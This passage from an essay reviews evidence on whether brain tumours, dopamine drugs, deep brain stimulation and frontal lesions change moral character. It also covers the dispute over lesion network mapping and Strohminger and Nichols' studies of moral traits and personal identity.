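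Records of earlier sexual interests exist for 26 of the patients. Of these, 21 had shown no sexual interest in children before the damage, and five had. If the records are right, hidden attraction explains only a minority of cases. But much of this information must come from the patients and their families, and a man accused of abusing a child has good reason to deny any earlier attraction. Joyal's table also lists an earlier interest for two men whom Scarpazza's team counted among its 19 new-onset cases. The original report on those two, *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances*, suggested that brain disease might have unmasked a predisposition by increasing their sexual drive.

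Joyal and Scarpazza's team agree that these patients differ from people with lifelong paedophilia and that nearly all the patients are impulsive. Joyal makes the better case that lost restraint is central, but an impulsive patient could also have a new desire. Lost restraint explains why the schoolteacher propositioned nurses, but it fits less well with his collection, which concentrated on children and adolescents. Joyal also points out that only one of the 64 patients was a woman. Women get frontal tumours and dementia too, so if lost restraint were the whole explanation, more of the patients should be women.

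Better evidence would have to cover attraction as well as conduct. Joyal proposes asking patients about their sexual fantasies, which case reports seldom mention. Testing attraction before and after surgery would be even more useful, because the explanations predict different results. If the tumour had released an old attraction, a recovered patient should still feel it but be able to resist it. If the tumour had created the attraction, it should disappear. If the patient had only become unselective, he should never have responded more to children than to other unsuitable people. If a patient used a computer to pursue his interest, dated files on it could also show when the interest started.

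Little evidence of this kind exists. *A Temporal Link Between Epileptiform Brain Activity, Schizotypy, and Pedophilia* mentions an earlier patient whose sexual interest in children almost vanished on anticonvulsant drugs, which suggests that the desire itself can change, not only the patient's restraint. The specialists in the 2023 survey did not reach agreement on whether a reaction-time test of unconscious associations could help establish when a patient's urges began. Only 69% of the case authors and 57% of the editors thought it could, and the survey required 75% for agreement.

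Even a new desire would not amount to a new value, just as a smoker's craving does not. The schoolteacher hid his behaviour and was in despair about it, so he probably still thought it was wrong. This is harder to say of the paediatrician, who did not seem to see what was wrong.

### Dopamine drugs

A drug can change behaviour without destroying tissue, and stopping a drug is much easier than removing a tumour. Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and in motivation by rewards. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine. Some patients on these drugs start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively, and a few lose their savings or their marriages.

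The DOMINION study, by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, examined 3,090 patients under treatment in the United States and Canada. Psychiatric Times reports that 13.6% had at least one such disorder: 5.7% bought things compulsively, 5.0% gambled, 4.3% binged on food and 3.5% had compulsive sexual behaviour. The rate was 17.1% among patients taking an agonist and about 7% among those who were not, the latter according to MDedge's report of the first results.

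That is a large difference, but patients were assessed only once. Doctors also tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients, who may be more inclined to gamble anyway. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) followed patients over time. According to the American Academy of Neurology, it included 411 people diagnosed within the previous five years and followed them for about three years on average. It estimated that around 46% of patients develop an impulse disorder within five years. The disorders were 4.2 times as common in people who had ever taken an agonist as in those who never had. The margin of error is wide, from 1.8 to 10.1, partly because 87% of the participants had taken an agonist, which left few for comparison.

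Corvol's team also found that higher doses and longer use of agonists were associated with more disorders, and that the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking them. Together, these findings are strong evidence that agonists cause the behaviour. The team found no comparable link for levodopa.

*Impulse control disorders in Parkinson and RBD* (2019) found these behaviours in 19.1% of people with early Parkinson's, and in many cases they persisted or got worse. Mood and social support affected how severe they were. Stopping an agonist can itself cause a withdrawal syndrome, with anxiety, low mood and craving for the drug, so the patient's old character may not return at once even when the gambling ends.

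More than four in five patients on agonists in the DOMINION study had no impulse disorder, so the drug can't be the whole cause. *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists* (2023) lists personality, family history and drug abuse among the factors that make such a disorder more likely. This raises the problem of hidden desires again. A retired man who empties the family account at a casino may have always felt some attraction to gambling and resisted it easily. The drug could have made the attraction many times stronger without making him think gambling is worthwhile. If he is ashamed of his gambling while taking the drug, and loses interest after stopping the drug, his values probably did not change. Few studies of these disorders include questions about how patients judged their own behaviour.

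### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and connects them to a device under the skin that sends regular electrical pulses. Doctors use it mostly for the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. They can turn the device off without another operation, so it ought to be an even better test than a drug of whether the old character returns when the physical cause is removed.

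Albert Leentjens and colleagues described the best-known case in 2004. Stimulation allowed a 62-year-old Dutchman to move, but it made him manic, and he behaved recklessly and ran up debts. With the device off, he was sane but bedridden. His doctors asked him in that state, when he was competent to decide, which life he preferred. He chose to have the device on and live in a psychiatric hospital. The mania came and went with the stimulation, which almost certainly caused it. His choice is also informative because he made it with his ordinary judgement.

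In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Music had never been important to him, though he had a broad taste and liked the Rolling Stones best. Some months after the operation he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, and from then on he wanted to listen to nothing else. Whenever the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. It is hard to see this as a hidden passion, and it is one of the clearest examples of a new liking that depends on a physical cause. But nothing suggests that his moral outlook also changed.

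Ethicists have written a great deal about such cases, perhaps too much. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles and concluded that the claim that stimulation changes personality had become a "bubble". Theoretical papers kept accumulating, but there were very few first-hand studies of patients, and much of the argument relied on single cases. Gilbert and colleagues did not deny that some patients change, but they asked for better ways to measure it.

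Jonathan Pugh and colleagues replied that the claim that deep brain stimulation changes personality had been exaggerated but not refuted, since a shortage of good studies doesn't show that stimulation leaves personality unchanged. They also argued that a patient's distress at feeling different deserves attention whether or not the electrodes directly caused it. They are right about the ethics, but this doesn't help establish the cause, and Gilbert and colleagues have the stronger position on that question. The specialists in the 2023 survey, which Gilbert co-authored, were also divided about stimulation. They accepted dopamine drugs as a possible cause of acquired paedophilia, but only 69% of the case authors and 44% of the editors agreed that deep brain stimulation might increase the risk.

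Studies that test patients before and after the operation have had mixed results. In a 2015 study, Uyen Pham and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 40 people with Parkinson's before surgery and after three months of stimulation. The patients rated themselves as less persistent after stimulation, and their relatives said the patients thought ahead less. The changes were modest, and the study had no comparison group.

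Eugénie Lhommée and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2018, using a trial that had randomly assigned 251 patients to stimulation plus drugs or to drugs alone. Over two years, compulsive and excessive behaviour decreased in the stimulation group and increased in the drugs-only group. This was probably because stimulation let doctors cut medication by 39% in the stimulation group, while it rose by 21% in the drugs-only group.

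An operation can therefore make one patient reckless through the current and another steadier by allowing a lower drug dose. A before-and-after comparison measures the two effects combined. To separate them, researchers would have to keep the drugs constant and switch the device on and off without telling the patient, then ask what he cares about as well as how impulsive he feels. Such a test is difficult to keep blind because patients often notice at once when their tremor returns.

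### Pressure and missing tissue

EVR's character changed for the worse after his operation and had not recovered eight years later, probably because surgeons removed part of his frontal lobes along with the tumour. A tumour that presses on the brain can reduce a region's blood supply enough to put it "to sleep", in the words of the CBS News report, with effects that resemble drunkenness. The region can work again once the pressure is gone if its cells and their connections have survived. Stopping a drug or switching off an electrode can also bring back the old character, because the cells are still there. Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) kills the cells, and no treatment restores them.

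The division is not exact, because prolonged pressure can also kill tissue and some drug-induced habits continue after the drug is stopped. But it does explain why families' experiences can differ so much between brain diseases. The schoolteacher's wife took him back, but a man with bvFTD usually gets worse as his wife watches.

When old concerns return quickly and without relearning, whatever sustained them must have survived. It doesn't quite follow that the patient had them all along. A sleeping mother still loves her children, because she will look after them as soon as she wakes, but the paediatrician was awake, talking and making decisions while he harmed a child. He may have still cared about children while the tumour blocked his concern, or he may have stopped caring for a time while his brain kept what it needed to start again. His recovery is compatible with both. The schoolteacher's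 despair before his tumour was removed is better evidence that a value lasted throughout.

We can learn even less from a failure to recover. A pianist who loses a hand can no longer play as she did, but she may know the music as well as ever. EVR's lost frontal tissue could not grow back, so he would have shown no recovery over eight years whether his values were permanently blocked or lost.

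## How often frontal damage changes moral character, and whether one brain network explains it

Doctors write case reports about patients who surprise them, so a man who loses part of his frontal lobe and stays a considerate husband rarely appears in a journal. The cases of EVR, the schoolteacher and the paediatrician therefore can't show how often such damage changes someone's character. To find that out, researchers need groups of patients chosen for their injuries rather than their behaviour.

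### Groups chosen for their injuries

The best-known group comes from the Vietnam Head Injury Study, which has spent decades following American veterans with penetrating head wounds and uninjured veterans of the same war. In 1996 Jordan Grafman and colleagues compared 279 of the wounded men with 57 uninjured ones, using questionnaires about aggression that the men and their families filled in. Men with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) scored higher than both the uninjured men and men with wounds elsewhere in the brain. Their aggression was more often verbal than physical.

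The comparison with other wounded men is valuable because both groups had been to war and had brain injuries. But a man who shouts at his family more than he used to may still value them as much as he did before. Few of the men had the relevant damage, too. *Brain networks involved in the influence of religion on empathy* drew on the same veterans about four decades after their injuries and had only 14 of 109 wounded men in its vmPFC-damage group.

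Head injuries in general often change personality, though not necessarily moral character. Burns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, combined 17 studies and estimated that about 29% of patients develop a personality disorder as a result of the injury. Their estimate for personality change of any kind was 68%, but it was unstable. It fell to 42.5% when they corrected for studies that may have gone unpublished, and rose to 73.7% when they left out one unusual study.

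Neither figure measures how often moral character changes. Of the 101 studies that Burns and colleagues reviewed, 21 listed irritability or frustration as part of personality change and 17 listed depression, but only three listed loss of empathy and one listed criminality. A woman who has been tired, irritable and sad since a car crash could therefore count as changed even if she still cares about the same things.

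The answer also depends on whom researchers ask. Five years after a severe injury, 80% of relatives and 69% of patients in one of the reviewed studies thought the patient's personality had changed, but they hardly agreed on which traits had changed. Two studies that used a standard personality questionnaire found few changes within the first year.

Some patients improve. In 2020 Marcie King and colleagues at the University of Iowa asked relatives or friends to rate 97 people who had had a stroke, a tumour operation or some other sudden damage to one part of the brain. The ratings covered social behaviour, irritability, dulled emotion, distress, and planning. Fifty-four patients had changed for the worse, 21 had not changed, and 22 had changed for the better in at least one respect. One woman's husband said she had been stern and grumpy before her operation and laughed and joked more afterwards.

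The patients who improved had been more difficult than the others to begin with, so they had more room for improvement, and relatives rated the past from memory. Still, improvement was associated with damage to particular areas, mainly the frontal poles, at the very front of the brain. King's team suggested that a lesion might dampen previously extreme traits. If so, the same loss of feeling could make a bad-tempered man easier to live with and an affectionate man seem cold. The bad-tempered man would not necessarily have come to value patience.

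Researchers still have no good estimate of how often damage limited to the frontal lobes makes people callous or dishonest. It probably happens to a minority, because many patients don't meet even broad definitions of personality change, and most of those who meet them have other problems.

### Stronger political engagement or a change of side

Researchers can also look for changed values in an unselected group by studying political opinions. In 2025 Shan Siddiqi, Grafman and colleagues studied 124 of the wounded Vietnam veterans. According to ScienceBlog, the men reported how interested they were in politics and how often they followed political news and discussed politics with others.

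Brain damage was related to how strongly the men engaged with politics, but not to which side they took. TUN's *Study Uncovers Brain Areas Tied to Political Intensity* reports that prefrontal damage was associated with stronger engagement and amygdala damage with weaker engagement, even after the researchers adjusted for party, education and personality. The pattern was similar in conservatives and liberals. In The Tribune's *Damage to brain region that helps with 'self-control' could intensify political passions*, Grafman suggests that emotion affects how people express political beliefs they already have, but does not determine their ideology.

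That fits the view that frontal damage alters feeling and restraint more than values. It also makes the woman with frontotemporal dementia who turned against conservatives look unusual. But the researchers had no record of the men's politics before they were wounded. If a few men had moved left and a few others right, the changes would have cancelled out in the average. A man who argues about politics more than his neighbours do may care more about it, or he may just be less able to stop himself.

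Northwestern University's *Study identifies brain areas that influence political intensity* (2025) reports that clinical assessments rarely include questions about political behaviour, and that Grafman thinks they should cover changes in patients' political attitudes since the injury.

### How lesion network mapping works

Siddiqi's team used lesion network mapping, which considers what each damaged area normally connects to as well as where the damage is. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists uncover links between brain damage and how intensely people engage*, describes the relevant damage as affecting areas connected to regions for emotion and cognitive control. Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and colleagues introduced the technique in 2015 to explain why lesions in quite different places can cause the same symptom. They reasoned that a lesion may disturb distant regions that depend on the damaged one.

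A typical study has four steps:

1. Researchers trace each patient's lesion onto a standard image of the brain.
2. They turn to scans of about 1,000 healthy people lying at rest. For every other point in the brain, they measure how closely its activity rises and falls with activity at the site of the lesion. Points that rise and fall together count as connected. Averaging over the healthy people gives a map of what that site usually connects to.
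3. They lay the maps for all the patients on top of one another and look for regions that most of the lesions connect to, for example at least 75% of them.
4. They compare these maps with maps of lesions that caused other symptoms, to check that the connections are particular to the symptom they are studying. This is the specificity test.

The patients need no special scan, so researchers can use pictures printed in old case reports. But nobody has checked whether the connection was broken in the patient, or whether that patient's brain was wired like the average one.

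### Offenders with lesions

In 2018 Ryan Darby and colleagues applied the method to crime. They found 40 published cases of offenders with brain lesions, including 17 in which the lesion clearly preceded the offending. Those 17 lesions were in different places, but the maps suggested a shared network that included the vmPFC. Dugré and Potvin note in *The origins of evil* (2022) that Darby's team linked this network to moral decision-making more closely than they linked the network for other lesions. The findings suggested that there might be one brain network for moral conduct.

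The cases are weaker evidence than that suggests. Dugré and Potvin calculate that antisocial behaviour was reported nine years after the lesion on average, which leaves plenty of time for other causes. The patients' average age when injured was under 24, with a wide spread, so some may have been injured before they formed adult values. The reports described 12 of the 17 as aggressive and five as deceitful. Ten showed a lack of remorse, empathy or feeling, so callousness was far from universal even among people selected for offending.

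Dugré and Potvin then mapped the same 17 lesions using 143 brain-imaging studies of 5,913 people with antisocial behaviour, instead of data from healthy people at rest. They looked for regions that were abnormally active or inactive together with the site of each lesion. No region appeared on more than five of the 17 maps, even with a lenient statistical threshold. The maps fell into four groups, which Dugré and Potvin associate with different processes, such as reading emotional faces and responding to rewards. Their result doesn't refute Darby's, because they changed both the data and the method, but it does show that finding a single network depends on those choices.

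In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026), Miller, Lu, Darby and colleagues collected 61 published cases of people who became aggressive or irritable after a brain lesion. They mapped the brain regions connected to each lesion. These maps had less in common than those in several earlier studies, so the team sorted them by similarity and got two groups. In 14 cases, the lesions connected to the anterior cingulate cortex and resembled lesions that stop people from moving or speaking of their own accord. In the other 47, they connected to the vmPFC. The team suggests that aggression comes from disturbed motivation in the smaller group and from lost restraint in the larger one.

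Of the 30 patients who had committed crimes, 25 were in the vmPFC group. That group contained 47 of the 61 patients, so about 23 of the 30 would be expected in it if crime were unrelated to the grouping. The crime rate was 53% in the vmPFC group and 36% in the other group, which had only 14 patients, so one patient more or less would change its rate by seven percentage points. The case descriptions showed no clear difference between the groups in impulsiveness, irritability or lack of remorse.

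The vmPFC group's map looked much like Darby's crime map, but 29 of the patients had also been in Darby's study, so the resemblance is not independent confirmation. A map of aggression from a separate group of 182 people with head injuries matched the smaller group's map far better than the vmPFC group's (correlations of 0.55 and 0.16). Perhaps the vmPFC is prominent in published cases partly because doctors tend to write up patients who commit crimes.

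### Whether every condition gives the same map

A more basic objection appeared in January 2026. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, noticed that published maps for addiction, migraine, schizophrenia, vertigo and several other conditions looked almost alike. They argue that the arithmetic of the method makes this happen. If each lesion covers one small region, the combined map is in essence

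map(r) = C(lesion 1, r) + C(lesion 2, r) + … + C(lesion n, r)

Here C(i, r) is how strongly region i connects to region r in the healthy volunteers, and map(r) is the value the method gives to region r. Every study that uses those volunteers has the same table of connections, C, and the patients determine only which rows are added up.

Some brain regions have so many connections that they rank highest when researchers add up the connections of lesions scattered around the brain. Similarly, if someone listed the flights from twenty small airports picked at random, a few large hubs would be on most of the lists. In simulations, sets of 20 to 25 scattered lesions produced maps that correlated at more than 0.62 with a simple count of each region's connections.

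Van den Heuvel and colleagues reanalysed 102 published maps, and 78 of them showed a significant trace of this general pattern. The map of political involvement from Siddiqi's study was one of their examples. They also replaced real lesions with random ones. For a condition in which patients lose the sense of controlling their own actions, maps made from completely random lesions typically correlated at 0.84 with the published map. They had the original lesion data for 78 maps, and 70 of these did not differ significantly from maps made with random lesions. Luca Cocchi, a member of the team, told The Transmitter (*Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*) that the method is probably beyond saving.

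Siddiqi and Fox replied within weeks. *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) reports that they reanalysed their data and concluded that their maps do differ between conditions. They argue that researchers had long known the maps overlap, and that the specificity test therefore compares each set of lesions with lesions that cause other symptoms. Siddiqi complained that the critics had not applied such tests. Fox conceded that his group had never published clear instructions for the whole procedure.

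In their paper, the critics say they think the specificity test is too easy to pass. A comparison group with many different symptoms has lesions all over the brain, so its average map is just the general pattern again. In their simulations, sets of lesions that overlapped only slightly in space passed the combined tests 64% of the time, and almost all sets with somewhat more overlap passed.

Siddiqi and Fox are right that a map that differs reliably from the maps for other conditions can't consist only of hubs. But a set of lesions could produce such a map just because many of them are in the same part of the brain, which researchers can see without looking up any connections.

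František Váša, a neuroscientist at King's College London who has not used the method, thinks the truth is somewhere in between, because the maps are similar but not identical. Cui, Zhu and colleagues offer the best support for this view in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (2026). They moved each lesion to random places in the brain 10,000 times, preserving its size and shape and the amount of overlap between lesions, and kept only the connections that were stronger than random placement would produce. Some regions passed this test for amnesia, stuttering and visual problems. None passed for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from ten conditions, or for made-up lesions, as expected if the test is sound.

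So the method can probably be repaired for some symptoms, but Cui and colleagues did not test crime, aggression or politics. Doctors can tell fairly precisely whether someone is blind in part of the visual field, but they describe callousness in many different ways, often from a relative's account. A map of callousness therefore seems less likely to pass such a test.

### Evidence that does not depend on the maps

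Even if the critics are right, most of the evidence that vmPFC damage affects moral feeling and conduct still stands, because it doesn't depend on maps of brain connections. The 1996 study of veterans and the experiments on judging moral dilemmas and failed murder attempts compared people by where their injuries were. The evidence from recoveries after surgery doesn't depend on the maps either. McCormick and colleagues also didn't need them when they used relatives' ratings to compare patients with damage in different places. Patients with vmPFC damage had become more irritable and less emotional than those with hippocampal damage, who were more easily overwhelmed, although the hippocampal group was small.

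The claim that one network explains why brain damage leads to crime would lose its main support, and so would Scarpazza and colleagues' similar claim about acquired paedophilia. Miller's two types of aggression would also be doubtful. Van den Heuvel and colleagues show that when lesions are close together, the method mostly reproduces whichever standard brain network contains them. Sorting almost any large collection of lesions might therefore produce groups like Miller's, whatever the patients' symptoms.

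The study of veterans' politics found no brain network for ideology. If its method can barely distinguish one condition from another, that result is poor evidence that brain damage doesn't change people's political opinions.

Even a sound map of offenders' lesions would not show how likely such damage is to make someone offend, because it leaves out people with similar damage who never broke the law. To find that out, researchers would have to use the map to predict which newly injured patients will change, and then follow all of them. Askham mentions a 2020 study that tried something similar with stroke patients, but the method failed to predict their behavioural problems.

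## The view that moral character makes someone the same person

The psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols think that most people give moral character more weight than memory when judging whether someone is still the same person. Their paper *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015) quotes a woman whose husband had frontotemporal dementia, who said it was as if a different person had crawled into his skin. If he still remembered their wedding, as many people with the disease do at first, she was mistaken according to the best-known theory of personal identity, which makes memory the test of whether someone is the same person.

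### Locke's prince and cobbler

The memory theory comes from the English philosopher John Locke. In its simplest form, it says that someone today is the same person as someone in the past if they remember that person's life. In the late seventeenth century, Locke imagined the soul of a prince entering the body of a cobbler and bringing the prince's memories with it. Everyone sees, he wrote, that this man would be the same person as the prince, "accountable only for the prince's actions". Locke was interested in the question because of responsibility, since it would be unjust to punish the prince for what the cobbler did.

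Later writers found the idea natural. The psychologist William James wrote in 1891 that a man who woke up with no memory of his past would feel and say that he was a changed person. In 1985 the neurologist Oliver Sacks described a patient who had lost most of his past and could not form new memories, and wondered whether the disease had "de-souled" the man. After watching him take the sacrament at Mass, Sacks decided that it had not.

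Strohminger points out in *Identity Is Essentially Moral* that "everyone sees" is a claim about people's opinions, so researchers can test it. Early tests seemed to support Locke. In a 2005 experiment by Sergey Blok and colleagues, people read about a man called Jim who needs a brain transplant after a car accident. They were more likely to say that the patient was still Jim if his memories had survived. But the experiment only compared losing memories with losing nothing, and losing some other part of the mind might have mattered just as much.

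Strohminger and Nichols propose instead that people treat moral traits as more essential to who someone is than any other part of the mind, including memories and the tastes that distinguish one person from another. They call this the essential moral self hypothesis.

This hypothesis is about what people think, so a philosopher could accept it and still say that people are wrong. It would be harder for Locke to say this, because his example relies on what everyone supposedly sees. Some philosophers, including Jesse Prinz and Nichols himself, have suggested that moral character may really be the most important part of personal identity.

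### Five experiments with imagined changes

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) tested the hypothesis in five online experiments with Americans. In the first, 148 people each read a new version of Jim's story with one of five endings. Jim is an accountant who has a car crash in 2049, and surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain with tissue from a frozen stock. In one ending, Jim thinks and acts just as before. In each of the others, he has lost his ability to recognise objects, all his desires, all his memories from before the accident, or his moral conscience. Participants then said how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

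The average answer was 2.3 when nothing mental had changed, 2.7 when Jim could not recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. The neutral point was 4, so people tended to deny that the patient was Jim only when he had lost his conscience, and they denied it fairly mildly.

When participants explained their answers, 61% of those who read about the lost conscience said that morality itself gives a person his identity. Only 34% of those who read about the lost memories said the same of memory. One of the others in the memory group thought that Jim would be a different person because, without anything he had learned growing up, he would have a different character.

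In the story about the lost conscience, Jim can no longer judge right from wrong, and other people's suffering no longer moves him. Brain damage often causes one of these losses without the other. EVR could still reason well about right and wrong after his operation, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would think he was still the same man. Participants were also told that Jim otherwise "thinks and acts the same way as before the accident", which is hard to imagine of someone without a conscience. They may have pictured him doing cruel things that the story never mentioned.

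In the second experiment, which covered many more traits, Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 people to imagine pills that each permanently change one part of the mind and leave the rest alone. For each of 62 traits, participants rated how much a person would change after a pill removed it, from 0% (the same person as before) to 100% (completely different). Moral traits averaged 60.7%, personality traits such as shyness 51.8%, desires and preferences 40.4%, memories 39.2%, and perceptual abilities such as seeing colour 37.7%.

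The average for memories combines very different ratings. Participants thought that losing traumatic memories would change a person by 65.5%, slightly more than losing empathy for other people's suffering (64.3%), and that losing cherished memories of time with one's parents would change them by 53.4%. The figures were only 21.7% for losing memories of commuting to work and 20.4% for forgetting how to ride a bike. Participants rated the change from no longer recognising loved ones at 69.0%, compared with 18.9% for no longer recognising celebrities.

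Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to identity when they connect a person to other people. That may be right, but the average for a category also depends heavily on which items the researchers put in it. Of the six memory items, two were skills and one was knowledge of maths, none of which Locke had in mind. The traumatic memories and the memories of parents average 59.5% between them, almost the same as the moral traits. So the experiment doesn't show that people think the most important memories count for much less than morals. The transplant story is better evidence against Locke, because Jim loses all his memories at once and people still think losing his conscience would change him more.

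The moral category was also broad, including politeness, cowardice and "being a jerk" along with psychopathy. *Putting your money where your self is* observes that the distinction between moral and non-moral traits is rather ambiguous, and that conscientiousness could fall on either side. Strohminger and Nichols counted conscientiousness as moral but industriousness as personality.

Moral traits also ranked first in the other three experiments. In one, 318 people imagined Jim's soul moving into a new body and rated from 1 to 7 how likely each trait was to go with it. Moral traits averaged 4.7, memories 4.2 and bodily traits 2.2. The order was the same whether or not people believed in souls. In another, 118 people imagined that someone had been reincarnated with their "true self" intact and chose which of two traits had survived. They chose honesty 89% of the time it was an option, and intelligence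 38%. The phrase "true self" may have led people to choose moral traits more often, because people tend to assume that the true self is good.

In the last experiment, which was closer to ordinary life, Strohminger and Nichols asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend they had not seen for forty years. Every moral change scored higher than every non-moral change. For example, becoming cruel scored 70.6%, while having childhood memories fade scored 48.5%. Participants also estimated how common each change is as people get older. Rare changes scored slightly lower than common ones, which suggests that moral change does not seem important only because it is unusual.

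### Relatives of people with dementia

Most participants in these experiments had probably never watched someone lose their conscience, so for their 2015 study Strohminger and Nichols recruited 248 people who had a relative or friend with a degenerative brain disease. Seventy-six of the patients had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys muscle control. About three-quarters of the participants described a spouse or partner, and most saw the patient every day.

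Relatives rated how much the patient still seemed the same person underneath, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three diseases interfered with daily life to about the same extent, so the differences do not simply reflect how disabled the patients were. Even for frontotemporal dementia, the average was the middle of the scale, so most relatives seem to have thought that some of the old person was left, and the woman who felt that a stranger had taken over her husband's body was not typical.

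A comparison of diseases can't show which symptom is responsible, because many patients have several. Strohminger and Nichols used a structural equation model to separate the symptoms. It works roughly like this:

1. Relatives rated how much the patient had changed on 30 traits since the illness began. Fifteen were moral, such as honesty and compassion, and fifteen were not, such as curiosity and humour. Any single rating is unreliable, so the researchers used what the fifteen moral ratings had in common as their measure of moral change. They measured personality change in the same way from the other fifteen. They measured perceived identity change from four questions, including the one about the person underneath and another about whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.
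2. They then estimated how well each of seven things predicted perceived identity change when the other six stayed the same. The seven were moral change, personality change, memory loss, trouble with language, trouble carrying out movements, depression and the length of the illness.
3. They expressed each estimate in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ, so that they could compare the seven with one another.

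The estimate for moral change was 0.73. If two patients are alike in the other six respects, but one has changed morally by one standard deviation more than the other, the model predicts that relatives will rate that patient's identity as more changed by 0.73 of a standard deviation. Trouble with language had a small effect of 0.15. The estimates for memory loss (−0.03) and personality change (−0.005) were practically zero. Together, the seven predictors accounted for 65% of the variation in perceived identity change.

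On these figures, a woman whose husband has forgotten their wedding but is as gentle as ever will probably feel she still has her husband. The family of the actor Gene Wilder, who died with Alzheimer's disease in 2016, seem to have felt this way. His nephew said the illness never took over his gentle core personality.

The weakest point of the study is that the same person supplied all the ratings in one sitting. An exhausted and resentful wife may rate her husband as less honest, loyal and grateful than he is, and may also say that he seems like a stranger. Her mood would then make moral change look like a better predictor than it is. It would probably affect her ratings of his memory less, since it is easier to tell whether he has forgotten a name than whether he has become less loyal. Strohminger and Nichols also recruited their volunteers through online support groups, which may attract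 people who are finding the illness especially hard. The relatives had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier on average, so their ratings of change relied on a distant memory of what the patient used to be like.

The study also measured memory loss less well than moral change. The main model used a single rating of severity for memory loss but combined fifteen ratings for moral change, and unreliable measurement usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. Strohminger and Nichols ran a separate model for the Alzheimer's patients that combined five ratings of memory, and the estimate for memory loss rose to 0.28. This was not statistically significant, but a moderate effect could easily miss significance with only 114 patients. The estimate for moral change was 0.56 in the paper's text and 0.52 in its table, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. It is reasonable to infer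 that moral change matters more than memory loss to the relatives of people with Alzheimer's, but not that memory loss doesn't matter to them.

A third model, for the 76 patients with frontotemporal dementia, gave an estimate of 0.80 for moral change. For this model, Strohminger and Nichols measured moral change using four symptoms: antisocial behaviour, loss of empathy, loss of inhibitions and apathy. They included apathy because it tended to occur with the other three, but a person can become apathetic without becoming morally worse. In the transplant story, they had used the loss of all desires as a non-moral change to compare with the loss of conscience. They got the same result when they replaced the four symptoms with the fifteen moral traits, so apathy is probably not producing it.

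The models fitted the data only moderately well. A common measure of fit runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. The main model scored 0.89 and the one for frontotemporal dementia 0.83. Strohminger and Nichols cite a recommended minimum of 200 people for this kind of analysis, and neither single-disease model had close to that many. The estimates are therefore imprecise, but moral change was a much stronger predictor than the others in the main model and clearly stronger in the other two.

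Strohminger and Nichols also asked relatives how much their relationship with the patient had deteriorated. Greater moral change was associated with worse relationships, and perceived identity change statistically accounted for nearly all of that association. They infer that relatives first come to see the patient as a different person and then grow apart from them. They also tested the reverse order and found weaker estimates, but this is poor evidence about which came first because relatives answered every question on one occasion. To find out, researchers would have to question the same families several times as the disease progresses.

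### Identity as a way of keeping track of moral agents

If people do treat moral character as the core of identity, it is not obvious why. Nearly everyone has some empathy, so it doesn't help much in telling people apart. Fingerprints are much better for that, yet participants in the soul experiment thought they were the least likely trait to move to the new body.

Strohminger suggests that judgements of identity are chiefly for predicting how people will treat others, rather than for telling people apart. Few animals recognise one another as individuals in the way humans do, and those that do are social. An animal that helps others and expects help in return has to remember who helped it before and who cheated. Strohminger thinks that people keep track of individuals for the same reason. When they ask who someone is deep down, they want to know whether he will help or hurt them. A friend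 who loses his conscience is dangerous in a way that one who forgets last summer's holiday is not.

The explanation accounts well for the low scores of fingerprints and musical tastes, but less well for why anyone would conclude that a changed man is somebody else. Suppose a man cheats his neighbour out of some money and later becomes scrupulously honest. The man's present character is the neighbour's best guide to whether he will cheat again. But to get the money back, the neighbour has to keep treating the honest man as the one who cheated him. An animal that lost track of individuals whenever their characters changed would be bad at remembering cheats. Strohminger could reply that when a trusted friend turns callous, his past behaviour becomes a misleading guide and it is safer to treat him as a stranger, but that is a good reason to stop trusting him, not to think he is a different man.

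Strohminger also considers the possibility that people count as essential whatever they themselves value most. Moral traits would then come first because most people value them highly. In support of this, she reports that people who score high on psychopathy give morality less weight when they judge other people's identity. This is the only one of her studies in which she did not find the usual result. The two explanations are compatible, since people who depend on one another have good reason to value honesty. But if the second is right, relatives who valued different things in a patient could disagree about whether he is the same person.

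### Shared beliefs and contested ones

Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, tested both explanations. They separated moral beliefs that nearly everyone shares, such as that murder is wrong, from controversial ones, such as a belief about abortion. In their first study, 103 adults imagined one pill that would change a single thing about them and another that would do the same to a stranger called Chris. On average, participants thought changing a shared moral belief would change Chris by 43%, changing a controversial moral belief or a memory by 36%, and changing a preference by 27%. The gap between shared moral beliefs and memories was not statistically significant in this study, but it was in a second study of 266 people, where the averages were 49% and 40%.

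Participants in both studies judged controversial moral beliefs to be no more central to identity than memories. This counts against the idea that a belief is central to identity just because it is moral. The conservative woman who turned against conservatives after developing frontotemporal dementia changed her mind about controversial questions. If these results apply to real patients, her acquaintances would have thought she had changed less than a man who stopped seeing anything wrong with hurting people.

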